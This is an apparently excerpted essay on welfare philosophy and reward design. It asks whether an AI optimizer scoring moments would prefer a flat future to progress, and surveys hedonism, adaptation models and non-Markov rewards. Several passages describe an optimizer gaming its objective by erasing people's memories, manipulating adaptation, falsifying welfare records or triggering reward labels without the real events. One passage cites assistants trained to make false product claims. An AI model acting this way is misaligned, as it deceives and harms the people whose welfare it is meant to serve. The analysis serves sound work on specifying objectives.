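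One reply is to accept the result and explain why it seems wrong. Nobody can really imagine 77,000 years, let alone a billion, so intuitions about such lives may be weak evidence. Heathwood suggests that, in the related case of a man who lives happily among pigs, people notice that the life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, and mistake this for a lack of well-being. Crisp himself didn't think objections of this kind settled the matter, and in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) he asks philosophers to take hedonism more seriously.

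Another reply comes from John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity are separate features of a pleasure that people can trade off, as they do with wine, and that this helps Mill answer the oyster case. But trading them off at a fixed rate can't help, because enough poor wine would still be worth more than one great bottle. The reply needs some limit on how far extra quantity can make up for lower quality.

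A third reply matters more for the question of a flat future. The oyster's life has more total welfare only because it lasts longer. Over equal lengths of time, Haydn's life would have a thousand times as much welfare in the example above. So an optimizer with a fixed stretch of time to fill would choose years like Haydn's, or better ones. It might choose oysters if they took so few resources to sustain that it could have vastly more of them. That would be a serious objection to adding up welfare across time or across minds, but it has little to do with the order of moments. Someone can be sure that no oyster's life could match Haydn's and still think that Haydn's life would have been just as good with its moments in reverse order.

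### Do repeated pleasures count?

Hedonists disagree about whether repeated pleasures make a life better. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing qualitatively new into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to how well that life goes. He wants to explain why Porky, Feldman's example of a man who spends many years having sex with pigs and loves it, doesn't have a very good life however long it lasts. Bramble thinks that bodily pleasures are less pleasurable than they seem and soon stop bringing anything new. Love, learning and art keep producing new kinds of pleasure, because each person, idea or novel is different.

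The same principle resolves the oyster case. After its first few hours, the oyster has had every pleasure it will ever have, and the remaining 77,000 years add nothing.

An obvious objection to Bramble's view is that people often seem to benefit from familiar pleasures. He considers a woman who enjoys her coffee every morning, and someone who enjoys the scent of a gardenia they have smelled a hundred times before. He replies that many of these pleasures are subtly new, because the company or the conversation has changed. Identical pleasures can still be useful, since they relax and revive us, and keep us going until something new comes along. He would presumably say the same about Bostrom's tea.

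Other hedonists might object that if pleasure is what matters, equal amounts of it must matter equally, but Bramble denies this. His hedonism rests on the idea that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects your experience, and variety among your pleasures depends on what you experience.

*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that pain creates a dilemma for Bramble's view that repeated pleasures don't count. If repeated pains don't count either, imagine two people who have each felt one kind of pleasure and one kind of pain. The first goes on to repeat the pleasure forever, and the second repeats the pain forever. Neither life changes in value, so eternal bliss is no better than eternal agony. If repeated pains do count, a long life of familiar pleasures with an occasional familiar headache gets worse with every headache, and the pleasures never make up for it. The paper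 concludes that Bramble should give up the claim about repetition.

He could weaken it instead. Suppose a pleasure is worth 10 the first time and half as much each time after that. The total value of endless repeats would then approach 20 but never exceed it, so Haydn's life would still be better than the oyster's, and the morning coffee would still be worth something. But pain would remain a problem, though a milder one. If pains fade in the same way, an eternity of one unchanging agony is only twice as bad as its first instance. If they don't, he would have to explain why pleasures do.

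In a later book, Bramble goes further and denies that anyone has a level of well-being at a time, which would leave the additive view with nothing to add up. Bradley replies in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that people talk sensibly about lives that start badly and get better, and that it would be a pity to have to call this nonsense.

Even if Bramble is right about repetition, his principle supports novelty and gives no reason to want improvement. It would count against an optimizer that kept one person in the same perfect afternoon forever, but not against one that gave that afternoon once to each of a billion people, because it would be new to each of them.

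## The case that progress already counts within each moment

The arguments so far have mostly compared pairs of lives that contain the same total welfare in a different order. Philosophers who think progress already counts within each moment doubt that such pairs are so easy to find. If a woman wins a prize after twenty years of failure, the day she wins may be better for her than it would be for someone who always wins. On this view, improvement matters because it makes particular days better, so an optimizer that measured each day correctly would already count it.

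In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman considers a reply of this kind, that people may prefer the improving life only because they tacitly reject the assumption that the totals are equal. He doubts it, since people can prefer the improving life without thinking that retirement at its best is better than childhood at its best, or that misery is worse in old age than in youth. But the reply doesn't have to rely on age. A comfortable retirement might be better for someone who struggled to reach it than for someone who was always comfortable.

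There are two ways to explain why a day would be better for someone whose life has improved. On the felt view, she enjoys knowing that it has, and the enjoyment is part of her welfare that day. On the relational view, her welfare that day depends partly on what happened at other times, whether or not she feels anything about it. The difference matters once an optimizer can change what people feel and remember.

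### Progress that people feel

Feldman defends attitudinal hedonism, the view that a life goes well when it contains the pleasure of being pleased about something, as a father may be pleased that his daughter has learned to swim. He argues that a careful version of this theory survives objections about the shape of a life. A person can be pleased that things are looking up. Hersch and Weltman's *A new well-being atomism* (2022) quotes another of Feldman's examples, in which a person takes pleasure in the thought that her earlier pains were meaningful. Each pleasure occurs on a particular day and counts towards that day's welfare. Kauppinen reports Feldman's suggestion that people who hear about a rising life tacitly add this kind of pleasure to it, even when told that the totals are equal.

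Dorsey calls this sort of explanation the Instrumental View, because it makes the slope of a life matter only through its effects. He compares Simpson with the coach, neither of whom cares which way their life is going, to try to rule it out. A hedonist has to say that the direction makes no difference in that case. This is a real objection to the felt view, but hedonists already accept similar implications elsewhere.

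There is good evidence that feelings respond to more than how much a person has. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness on a slider from 0 to 100. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54, a change small enough to be due to chance.

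The researchers' model, fitted to each person separately, explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in happiness. Happiness rose with the sums people took for certain, the average payoff of the gambles they chose, and prediction errors, meaning the difference between what a gamble paid and its average payoff. Recent events had the most influence, and a pound won five choices earlier had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound just won.

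To check whether people had lost track of their winnings, the researchers ran the task again with 22 people whose screens always showed the running total, and the same model fitted. They then released a shorter version for smartphones, which 18,420 people played. Earnings again rose on average, but happiness did not. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected rather than how well they are going.

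Later work broadly supports this, with some changes. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, ran a preregistered replication of the study, which FORRT's atlas of replications lists as successful. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, which helped people learn the odds, and not on how surprising the amount was. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's winnings also affect happiness, and that unequal outcomes lowered average happiness whichever person won more.

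These results support the felt view less than they may seem to, because doing better than expected is different from doing better than before. A patient who expected to lose a leg and loses only a toe may be delighted, though she is worse off than last month. Someone who correctly foresees a steady rise in her income gets no pleasant surprises from it. The laboratory effects also faded within a few choices, while the lives in Velleman's example take decades to improve. Moods last longer, and *Mood as Representation of Momentum* argues that they depend on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes. If so, a good mood could be a rough sign that things are improving, but only relative to what the person had come to expect.

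### Why minds might work this way

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to study why it might be useful for a mind to keep getting used to what it has. Their simulated learners searched a grid of 49 squares for food and scored one point for every step they spent on the food square. Some learned from that score alone, while others learned from an altered reward, which could subtract what the learner had come to expect, a fixed aspiration level, or both.

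The altered rewards worked much better. When the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, the ordinary learners scored 1,322 on average, and learners that compared each reward with an aspiration level scored 2,097. When the food moved every 1,250 steps in a 5,000-step run, the ordinary learners scored 840, and learners that used both expectations and aspirations scored 2,846.

An empty square gives a reward of 0. A learner with an aspiration level of 0.9 counts that as −0.9, so it soon leaves for squares it hasn't tried. When the food moves, the learner is quickly disappointed with the old square and starts searching again. The ordinary learner has built up such a high estimate of the old square that it stays there long after the food has gone.

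If the altered reward stands for happiness, as the researchers tentatively suppose, the best performers were often moderately unhappy. In another task, where the payoffs of ten options kept drifting, the learners that earned the most raised their aspiration level at every step and received less and less of the altered reward over time. The researchers tuned the settings to each environment, and they warn against generalizing to the real world.

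Dubey and colleagues also describe a learner whose aspirations are too low. With an aspiration level of −0.1, it gets a reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square, so it keeps visiting empty squares, collects plenty of reward, and will most likely never find the food. They call such a learner deluded. They did not study learners that could control their own happiness, but an optimizer told to maximize people's felt happiness might well be able to control that happiness.

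### What an optimizer would do with people who adapt

A simple model shows what such an optimizer would do. Let w be a person's actual level of welfare, leaving feelings about change aside, and b the level she is used to. Her felt happiness h is the difference between them, and at each step b moves a fraction a of the way towards w:

h = w − b

new b = b + a·h

Since b changes by a·h at every step, adding up all the steps gives

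total felt happiness = (final b − initial b) / a

The model gives some support to the felt view. The two lives run through 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 in opposite directions. If each person starts out used to her first level and a is 0.1, total felt happiness is about 38 for the rising life and about −43 for the falling life. An optimizer that maximized total felt happiness would therefore choose the rising life without being told to value improvement.

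But the total depends only on where b starts and ends. Suppose actual levels run from 0 to 10 and a person starts out used to 0. Once she is fully used to 10, her total is (10 − 0)/0.1 = 100, however she got there.

| Course of life | Total after 10 steps | Total after 50 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 10 and stays there | 65 | 99.5 | Approaches 100 |
| Climbs by 1 each step to 10 and stays there | 41 | 99.1 | Approaches 100 |
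| Jumps to 10 for 25 steps, then drops to 0 | 65 | 6.7 | Approaches 0 |
| Jumps to 10, with b reset to 0 before every step | 100 | 500 | Grows without limit |

A gradual rise in welfare produces no more total happiness than a sudden one, and with any discounting it counts for less because the happiness comes later. If welfare had no ceiling, the optimizer would have a reason to keep raising it. A level that rose by 0.1 at every step would eventually produce felt happiness of about 1 per step for as long as the rise continued. With a ceiling, though, the optimizer soon gets nearly all the happiness that real improvement can produce.

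The optimizer also can't gain by making people miserable and then cheering them up, because the fall subtracts as much as the rise adds. This result depends on people getting used to gains and losses at the same speed. If they adapted to losses twice as fast, with a = 0.2 on the way down, each cycle would add about 100 on the rise and subtract only 50 on the fall. The optimizer could then do better by putting people through endless ups and downs than by leaving them at 10.

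It could do even better by changing b directly. If it erased people's memories of the good life every night, each morning at level 10 would feel like the first. It could also switch off whatever process makes people adapt. In either case it would score 10 at every step, or 10,000 over a thousand steps, compared with less than 100 for someone who adapts normally. Crude control of this kind already exists. The review *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes an experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

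The model is too simple in at least one way, since people presumably also enjoy a good level of welfare for its own sake. Adding a term for that would give the optimizer a lasting reason to keep w high, but would not remove its reason to reset b.

### Counterfeit progress

Some people would be happy to have their adaptation switched off. Someone who enjoys her garden as much in its fortieth year as in its first has not obviously lost anything, and her garden is real. A hedonist can say that an optimizer that did this for everyone would simply have made them happy. But the felt view was supposed to explain how a momentary objective accounts for progress, and the objective scores this future, in which nothing gets better after the first day, higher than one in which things do get better.

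The outcome could be worse if the optimizer can push b below zero. A person whose actual level is 0 but who is somehow used to −10 has a felt happiness of 10. The optimizer then doesn't need to improve anything, much as the deluded learner doesn't need to find food.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost the whole specification of which feelings humans most enjoy, but without the idea that those feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He calls it "its own experience machine". This mind would report constant progress, and an objective based on felt progress would give it the highest score.

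A hedonist could respond by giving more weight to pleasure in a real improvement than to pleasure in an imaginary one. That would solve the problem of counterfeit improvements, as long as the objective could distinguish them from real ones. But someone's welfare would then no longer depend only on what she feels, and the theory would be close to the relational view.

### Welfare that depends on other times

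Campbell (2014), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, argues that people already think about their welfare in relational terms. Someone asked how she is doing today may well mention last week or tomorrow. He imagines a law student who spends years of effort and money on her degree. She is laying the groundwork for a career if she will eventually practice law, but wasting her time if she will fail and get nothing out of the attempt. Campbell thinks she is worse off now in the second case. The past can matter too. Reaching the summit of Everest in 1953 was a greater achievement for Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay because nobody had done it before.

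Dorsey and Kauppinen hold views of this kind. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, calls such views moment-externalist because they hold that the value of a moment depends partly on things outside it. On Dorsey's view, winning the Heisman Trophy, college football's highest award, was worth less to O. J. Simpson at the time because of his later downfall. Kauppinen's formula multiplies an event's contribution to a person's goals by the value of those goals and by how far her actions make her deserve success, then adds up the results for all the events in her life.

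On these views, the value of a life is still a sum, but the values being added change. Suppose the last two stages of the rising life, worth 15 and 20 taken alone, are each worth 2 more because they build on earlier effort. The rising life then totals 56 and the falling life 52, so an optimizer of the plain sum would choose the rising one. Brown argues that combining a plain sum with the value of shape requires stronger commitments than Dorsey recognizes. One is that Velleman's pair of lives can't exist as Velleman describes it, because lives that differ in shape in the relevant way will not have equal totals.

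Campbell argues for locating value in particular moments. Suppose a trusted friend writes to tell you that something is very bad for you, but not at any particular time. You are upset at first. Then you realize that it isn't bad for you now, wasn't yesterday and won't be tomorrow, and you decide you don't mind. Campbell takes this as a reason to doubt that such harms make sense. The story is effective, but Velleman could reply that the harm belongs to the sequence of moments as a whole, just as a tune can be dull even though no single note in it is.

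Counting progress within each moment also risks circularity. If a rising trend makes each moment better, the extra value changes the trend, which may change the extra value. Campbell avoids this by measuring the trend only in basic goods such as happiness and knowledge. Someone writing an objective could do the same by leaving the bonus for improvement out of the figures used to calculate it.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can say how well off the law student is today without knowing whether she will get her degree. Hersch and Weltman want a measure that can be determined at the time. Their "comprehensive momentary well-being" has three parts: what is good in the moment on its own, what is good about it in light of the past, and what is good about it in light of what the person expects. The work that led up to a Nobel Prize can therefore make it worth a great deal to a winner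 who is numb with surprise on the day and seldom thinks about it afterwards.

For the future, Hersch and Weltman count expectations instead of outcomes. An athlete's training is good for her if she can expect it to help her win, even if she then loses. They compare this to investments, which people price by their expected returns. They accept that their view leaves out some losses. If a physicist dies confident that his students will finish his life's work, and a freak accident then prevents them, the accident doesn't make his life worse on their view, unless people can be well or badly off after death.

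They leave open whether the expectations that matter are the ones people have or the ones they have reason to have. If actual expectations count, an optimizer can fill people with hopes and never fulfil them, but if only reasonable expectations count, it has to give people good grounds for hope, which is much harder to fake.

### Does the real past matter?

The same problem arises for the past. Suppose two champion runners have the same medals, the same strong legs and the same memories of twenty years' training, but only the first did the training, because the optimizer made the second this morning. They feel exactly alike, so a theory that counts only feelings must treat them as equally well off. Campbell can say that the first runner is better off because only she achieved something.

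It is less clear what Hersch and Weltman can say. They want a person's welfare at a time to depend only on that time, so they say that the prize gains its value from the present possibility of comparing it with past work, and that anything else that made the comparison possible "would serve just as well". Taken literally, this means that convincing false memories might be enough. They add that perhaps only real past events can allow this comparison. But if the second runner is worse off because her training never happened, then her welfare depends on something other than the present, and their view comes close to Campbell's.

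So the relational view protects against fake progress only if the objective depends on what really happened, for instance by including a reliable record of the past in the state. Erasing a woman's memory of last year would then not raise the optimizer's score, because last year would still have been as good as this one. A discovery that nobody had made would not raise the score either.

An objective like this could still favor a flat future. Campbell thinks the shape of a life makes a relatively minor difference to how well off someone is at any moment, compared with her happiness, knowledge and other basic goods. In the earlier example of a thousand-year history, staying at 100 throughout beat a steady climb from 50 to 100, which averages about 75. Being part of a climb would have to add more than 25 to the average year to reverse that result. If it added 5, the optimizer would choose the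 flat future. On the relational view, that choice would be right, because the objective already includes the value of progress, and that value is too small to make up the difference.

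## The case for objectives that score whole histories

Campbell counts progress by changing what each moment is worth. Someone who agrees with Velleman that the value lies in the whole sequence can count progress more directly, with an objective that scores whole histories. An optimizer would then pursue improvement because improvement raises its score, and nobody would have to decide whether the extra value belongs to the day a person succeeds, to the years she spent trying, or to all of them together.

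### Adding a memory of last year

A short life that runs through welfare levels of 2, 5 and 10 has the same total, 17, as one that runs through 10, 5 and 2. The two lives still tie if the objective applies the same function to each level before adding. If it squares each level, for example, both lives score 129. Each level contributes the same amount in either life, and a sum doesn't depend on order.

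Discounting favors the falling life over the rising one. An objective that gives later stages more weight can favor the rising life instead. If it multiplies the welfare level at each stage by the stage's number, the rising life scores 42 and the falling life 26. But this objective rewards good things merely for coming late, and Velleman doesn't think lateness matters in itself.

An objective can reward improvement itself if the state includes the previous level of welfare as well as the current one, and the objective adds half of every rise to the score.

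| Life | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 5 + 1.5 | 10 + 2.5 | 21 |
| Falling | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

The objective still scores one state at a time and adds up the scores, but an optimizer now selects the rising life. The choice of one half determines how much welfare the optimizer will give up for a rise. Here the falling life would need 4 more units of welfare to score as high as the rising one. A rule that rewards rises and ignores falls also gives an optimizer an incentive to cause falls.

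A Markov reward can do this much, but rewarding other patterns requires more of the history. If welfare in a life runs 5, 2, 4, the last stage is a rise but not a new best. An objective that rewarded only new bests would need a record of the best stage so far.

### From a verdict on a life to a score for each step

Suppose a judge can put a number on any history, including an unfinished one. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always turn these verdicts into rewards, by scoring each step according to how much it changes the verdict. If u is the verdict, h the history so far and t the next step, then

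reward for t after h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If half of every rise is added to total welfare, the rising life's history scores 2 after one stage, 8.5 after two and 21 after three. Each step's score is the increase in the history's score, so the steps score 2, 6.5 and 12.5. These add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel. If the optimizer discounts later steps, dividing each step's score by its discount factor in advance offsets the discounting.

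This works whatever the judge cares about. A judge who agrees with Velleman about marriage might value ten unhappy years at 10. If the eleventh year is happy because the couple worked through their troubles, the judge might raise the total to 40, but if it is happy because of a new partner, only to 20. The eleventh year then scores 30 in one history and 10 in the other, even if it is equally pleasant in both. The extra 20 reflects the judge's higher opinion of the previous ten years, and it is counted in the eleventh year because that is when the opinion changed. So the score for a step need not measure how well anyone is doing at the time.

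The state has to record any difference between histories that would change the judge's verdict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a whole sequence into scores for its steps, and it assumes that the system's representation distinguishes any two different beginnings. If a system stored both marriages as "ten bad years, then a good one", any score calculated from that summary would be the same for the eleventh year of each marriage.

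In practice, it therefore matters which facts the state records and who can alter them. An optimizer might falsify the record of last year's welfare level, just as it might falsify memories.

### Goals that a memoryless score cannot express

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and the preferences they stand for to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows how it affects the ranking of courses of action. On this view, a reward expresses a goal if it ranks courses of action as the goal does.

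*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of a fixed length. For each kind, it proves that in at least one environment, there is a goal that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho informally restate the result for acceptable policies as though every finite environment had such a goal. That stronger claim is false in trivial cases, such as an environment that offers only one action.

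One of the paper's examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A choice of career can have the same structure. Suppose someone will work for two decades and can spend each one in medicine or music. She thinks two decades of either career are equally good, and she thinks switching is worse because she values commitment. Suppose also that the objective adds up a score for each decade, that each score depends only on which decade it is and what she does in it, and that both committed lives score 20. Together, the two lives with a switch contain the same four combinations of decade and career as the two committed lives, so their scores must also add up to 40. At least one of them therefore scores 20 or more, so the objective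 does not express her goal. The problem disappears if the state in the second decade includes her first career.

To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Because the sets were random and not drawn from what people value, the experiment doesn't show how often real goals would fail in this way.

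The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Even when a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Someone who had to write an objective for the distant future would not know which environment to plan for.

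### The axiom that a value of improvement breaks

Bowling and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough. They start with four standard axioms for choice under risk. A person must be able to compare any two prospects, and her preferences must not form a cycle. If she prefers one prospect to another, mixing each with the same chance of a third must not change that. And if she ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good to her as the one in the middle.

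They call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, without discounting, someone adds an extra year to the start of one of two histories, and a coin toss then decides which history you live through. The axiom requires you not to care which history gets the extra year, since either way you have an even chance of living through it. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The researchers have also published a formal version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

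Caring about improvement breaks the fifth axiom. Let one history be a single year at 10 and the other a single year at 2, let the extra year be at 5, and add half of every rise as before:

Extra year before the 10: (17.5 + 2) / 2 = 9.75

Extra year before the 2: (7 + 10) / 2 = 8.5

The plain sum gives 8.5 in both cases. With a bonus for rises, the year at 5 is worth more before the 10 than before the 2, because it turns the 10 into an improvement. Discounting can't account for this, because under the general axiom an earlier year can only shrink the difference between two futures or leave it unchanged. Here the earlier year increases the difference between 10 and 2 from 8 to 10.5.

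People who value improvement need not be irrational. The first four axioms are plausibly requirements of rationality, though philosophers dispute them. Under the fifth, the past cannot change the worth of what follows, but Velleman and Kamm argue that it can. Bowling and colleagues find that a goal structured like the career example also violates this axiom. They say that enlarging the state fixes another violation, which involves attitudes to risk. This also works for improvement if the state for each year includes a record of the previous year.

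### Two aims that discount differently

An optimizer may need a memory even if nobody cares about order. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent hardly values play in the distant future. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two aims together gives these values:

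| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent does the same sum and gets the same answer, so it plays forever and ends up following the worst plan on the list.

Pitis proves that, with some technical exceptions, a preference that combines aims whose discount factors can differ must depend on history to meet three conditions. The conditions are that the preference satisfies the usual axioms for choice under risk, gives no reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed, and is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by each separate aim.

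The remedy is to record one extra number for each aim. After the first day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work falls to 0.9. On the second day, working from then on is worth 2.70 and one more day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent goes to work.

This makes the agent stick to its plan, but it also lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. Over a long history, people would have to follow their distant ancestors' preferences. Pitis therefore suggests letting old weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to think it should play every ten days. If past weights count for nothing, the plan is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. If they fade slowly, it is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, and the agent still ends up playing every ten days. Anyone writing an objective for a million years of progress would have to decide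 how long the first generation's idea of progress should count.

### Where more memory is not enough

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a goal combines several aims, a Markov reward can rank all policies as the goal does only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those aims. Except in degenerate cases, then, no Markov reward can express a rule that gives one aim absolute priority over another. Velleman's idea that no amount of happiness can make up for certain bad turns looks like such a rule.

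Scoring whole histories would not always help with absolute priority. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify objectives and shows that some priority rules cannot be represented by giving each policy a single number. A designer could still forbid the bad turns, but the optimizer would then follow a somewhat different rule.

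Attitudes to risk raise a similar difficulty. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible sequences alike have totals that differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. Neither change affects caution, so the reward for each step can't be adjusted to add caution while keeping the same ranking. A record does help here, because a system that tracks how much it has accumulated can use that total to determine when a gamble is worth taking.

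Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Some people who dislike the idea of a flat future may want something like this. They may accept a life that doesn't change, as long as people remain able to change it. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can give the same ranking as such a goal. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the condition about possibility makes no difference. A record of the past doesn't solve this, because the goal concerns things that may never happen.

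These results are about ranking all policies, and the limits are much weaker if only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate note that any policy with one fixed action for each state is optimal under some Markov reward. They don't think this helps much in practice, because real systems rarely find the best policy and need guidance in choosing among the rest. A very powerful optimizer might come closer to the best policy, so the result matters more for such a system. But to choose a reward that makes a particular policy optimal, the designers would already have to know which policy they wanted.

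Subramani and colleagues also show that some objectives that look suited to long histories leave out a great deal. Maximizing the long-run average reward doesn't distinguish between policies that lead to the same course of events after some finite time. A civilization that struggled upwards for a thousand years and then stayed at its peak would score the same as one that was at the peak from the start. Formulas in temporal logic can require that something happen eventually, or always, but each history either passes or fails, so in a world without chance such a formula can't rank three futures from best to worst. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods they studied are too hard to optimize in general. They considered only policies that depend on the current state alone, so some of their results may not hold for systems that act on what they remember.

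### Small machines that keep track of progress

In practice, designers rarely need the whole past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes decision processes in which the reward depends on the sequence of states so far. Its examples include a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and a reward given only the first time an agent reaches a goal.

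The first-time reward requires adding one bit to the state, to record whether anyone has reached the goal before. The enlarged process has the same actions with the same probabilities, and every policy for it corresponds to a policy of equal value in the original. Ordinary planning methods then work. A designer could use a similar bit to reward an optimizer for curing a disease once, but not for curing it again after everyone had forgotten the cure, provided that the bit was not erased too.

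A reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, does the same for longer sequences. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) uses a version with a finite set of nodes, one of which is the start. One rule determines the next node and another determines the reward, both based on the current node and the latest observation.

Their example is a treasure hunt. An agent gets a reward of 10 for finding a map, 25 for then hiring a guide, 90 for reaching the treasure and 35 for selling it to a jeweler. It could instead sell the map to a jeweler for 60, but then visiting the other jeweler would earn nothing. The reward for each visit depends on what the agent has already done, and the machine's current node records everything about the past that matters.

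A planner that uses a reward machine pairs each state of the environment with each of the machine's nodes. Rens and Raskin prove that every policy has the same expected value in this combined process as it had with the history-based reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies the idea to agents that receive only observations, adding the node of a perfect reward machine to what they observe.

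A few nodes, such as "happy", "in trouble", "worked through it" and "separated", would be enough to represent Velleman's two marriages. A happy year could then receive a higher reward if the couple had worked through their troubles. The labelling function, the rule that turns raw events into observations, is the difficult part. It would have to distinguish couples who had really worked through something from those who had merely stopped arguing. An optimizer could also exploit this rule, because triggering the label without the event would still produce the reward.

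Designers can sometimes have the agent learn the machine instead of writing it themselves. Rens and Raskin's agent does this with L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin. The agent can query which rewards would follow a given sequence of observations. It can also submit a complete machine to a teacher, who must give an example where the machine goes wrong if it is incorrect. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of nodes.

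Usually no teacher can confirm that a complete machine is correct, so the agent runs a finite set of tests. These can establish whether it is correct only if someone can put a limit on the number of nodes. Rens and Raskin also assume that the agent can restart and try again. Nobody can restart a civilization, so a machine for historical progress would have to come from simulations or from asking people to judge descriptions of histories.

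Later work relaxes some of these requirements. A standard reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition, so it can't represent rewards that vary by chance, as any measurement of welfare surely would. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to such rewards. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton to compare stretches of behavior and trains a reward model on the comparisons. It proves that the resulting policy is close to optimal if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. But the automaton replaces a human judge, so someone must already have written down the pattern to look for.

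### What the record costs

Every added fact multiplies the number of states that an optimizer may have to consider. The table supposes that welfare has ten possible levels.

| What the state records | Number of states | What the objective can reward |
|---|---|---|
| The current level | 10 | High welfare |
| The current and previous levels | 100 | Rises from one year to the next |
| The current level and the best earlier one | 100 | New bests |
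| The last ten levels | 10 billion | Any pattern within ten years |
| All levels for a hundred years | 10¹⁰⁰ | Any pattern within the century |

A simple preference for rising welfare is easy to specify, but an objective that can score century-long histories in any way at all is intractable if the optimizer has to treat every history separately. Most goals fall somewhere in between. Thiébaux and colleagues describe ways to keep only the distinctions that can still affect a reward, but they also show that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. If a reward depends on whether something was true exactly k steps ago, the state needs k extra bits, and each further step doubles the number of combinations.

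A finite machine also can't count without limit. This is why the logic that Thiébaux and colleagues discuss can't express a reward for taking equal numbers of steps left and right, and why no finite reward machine could check whether an endless history had contained as many good years as bad. That check would need a counter that could keep growing. For any history of limited length, a designer could add a counter to the state.

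Learning from verdicts on whole histories is also harder. If a judge prefers one century to another, we can't tell from the verdict which years made the difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects preferences between complete sequences of behavior, and suggests that this difficulty in assigning credit explains some of the noise in its results. Comparing shorter segments would make credit easier to assign, but a judge who sees only short segments can't reward longer patterns.

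### Assistants scored now or later

Companies that build AI assistants face a small version of this choice. They can train a model on how people rate its next reply or on how the whole conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tried the second approach. A simulated user continues the conversation after each candidate reply, and the reply's reward depends on how the conversation goes from there. A clarifying question can then score highly even if it looks unhelpful by itself.

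The model performed on average 18.5 percent better than the baselines across three test tasks, including writing documents, and automated judges rated its interactivity 46.3 percent higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and participants spent 10.4 percent less time. This kind of training rewards looking ahead but not improvement, because a good document counts the same however the conversation reached it.

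*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that people rate advice before they know how it turned out. A shopper may be delighted when an assistant claims that a product has the feature she wants, and find out only after buying it that it doesn't. Training on her first reaction rewards the false claim. The researchers instead showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In tests on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate ones. The simulated outcomes could even come from the AI's own model of the world. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to score histories that haven't happened yet, although a century of change is much harder to simulate than the outcome of a purchase.

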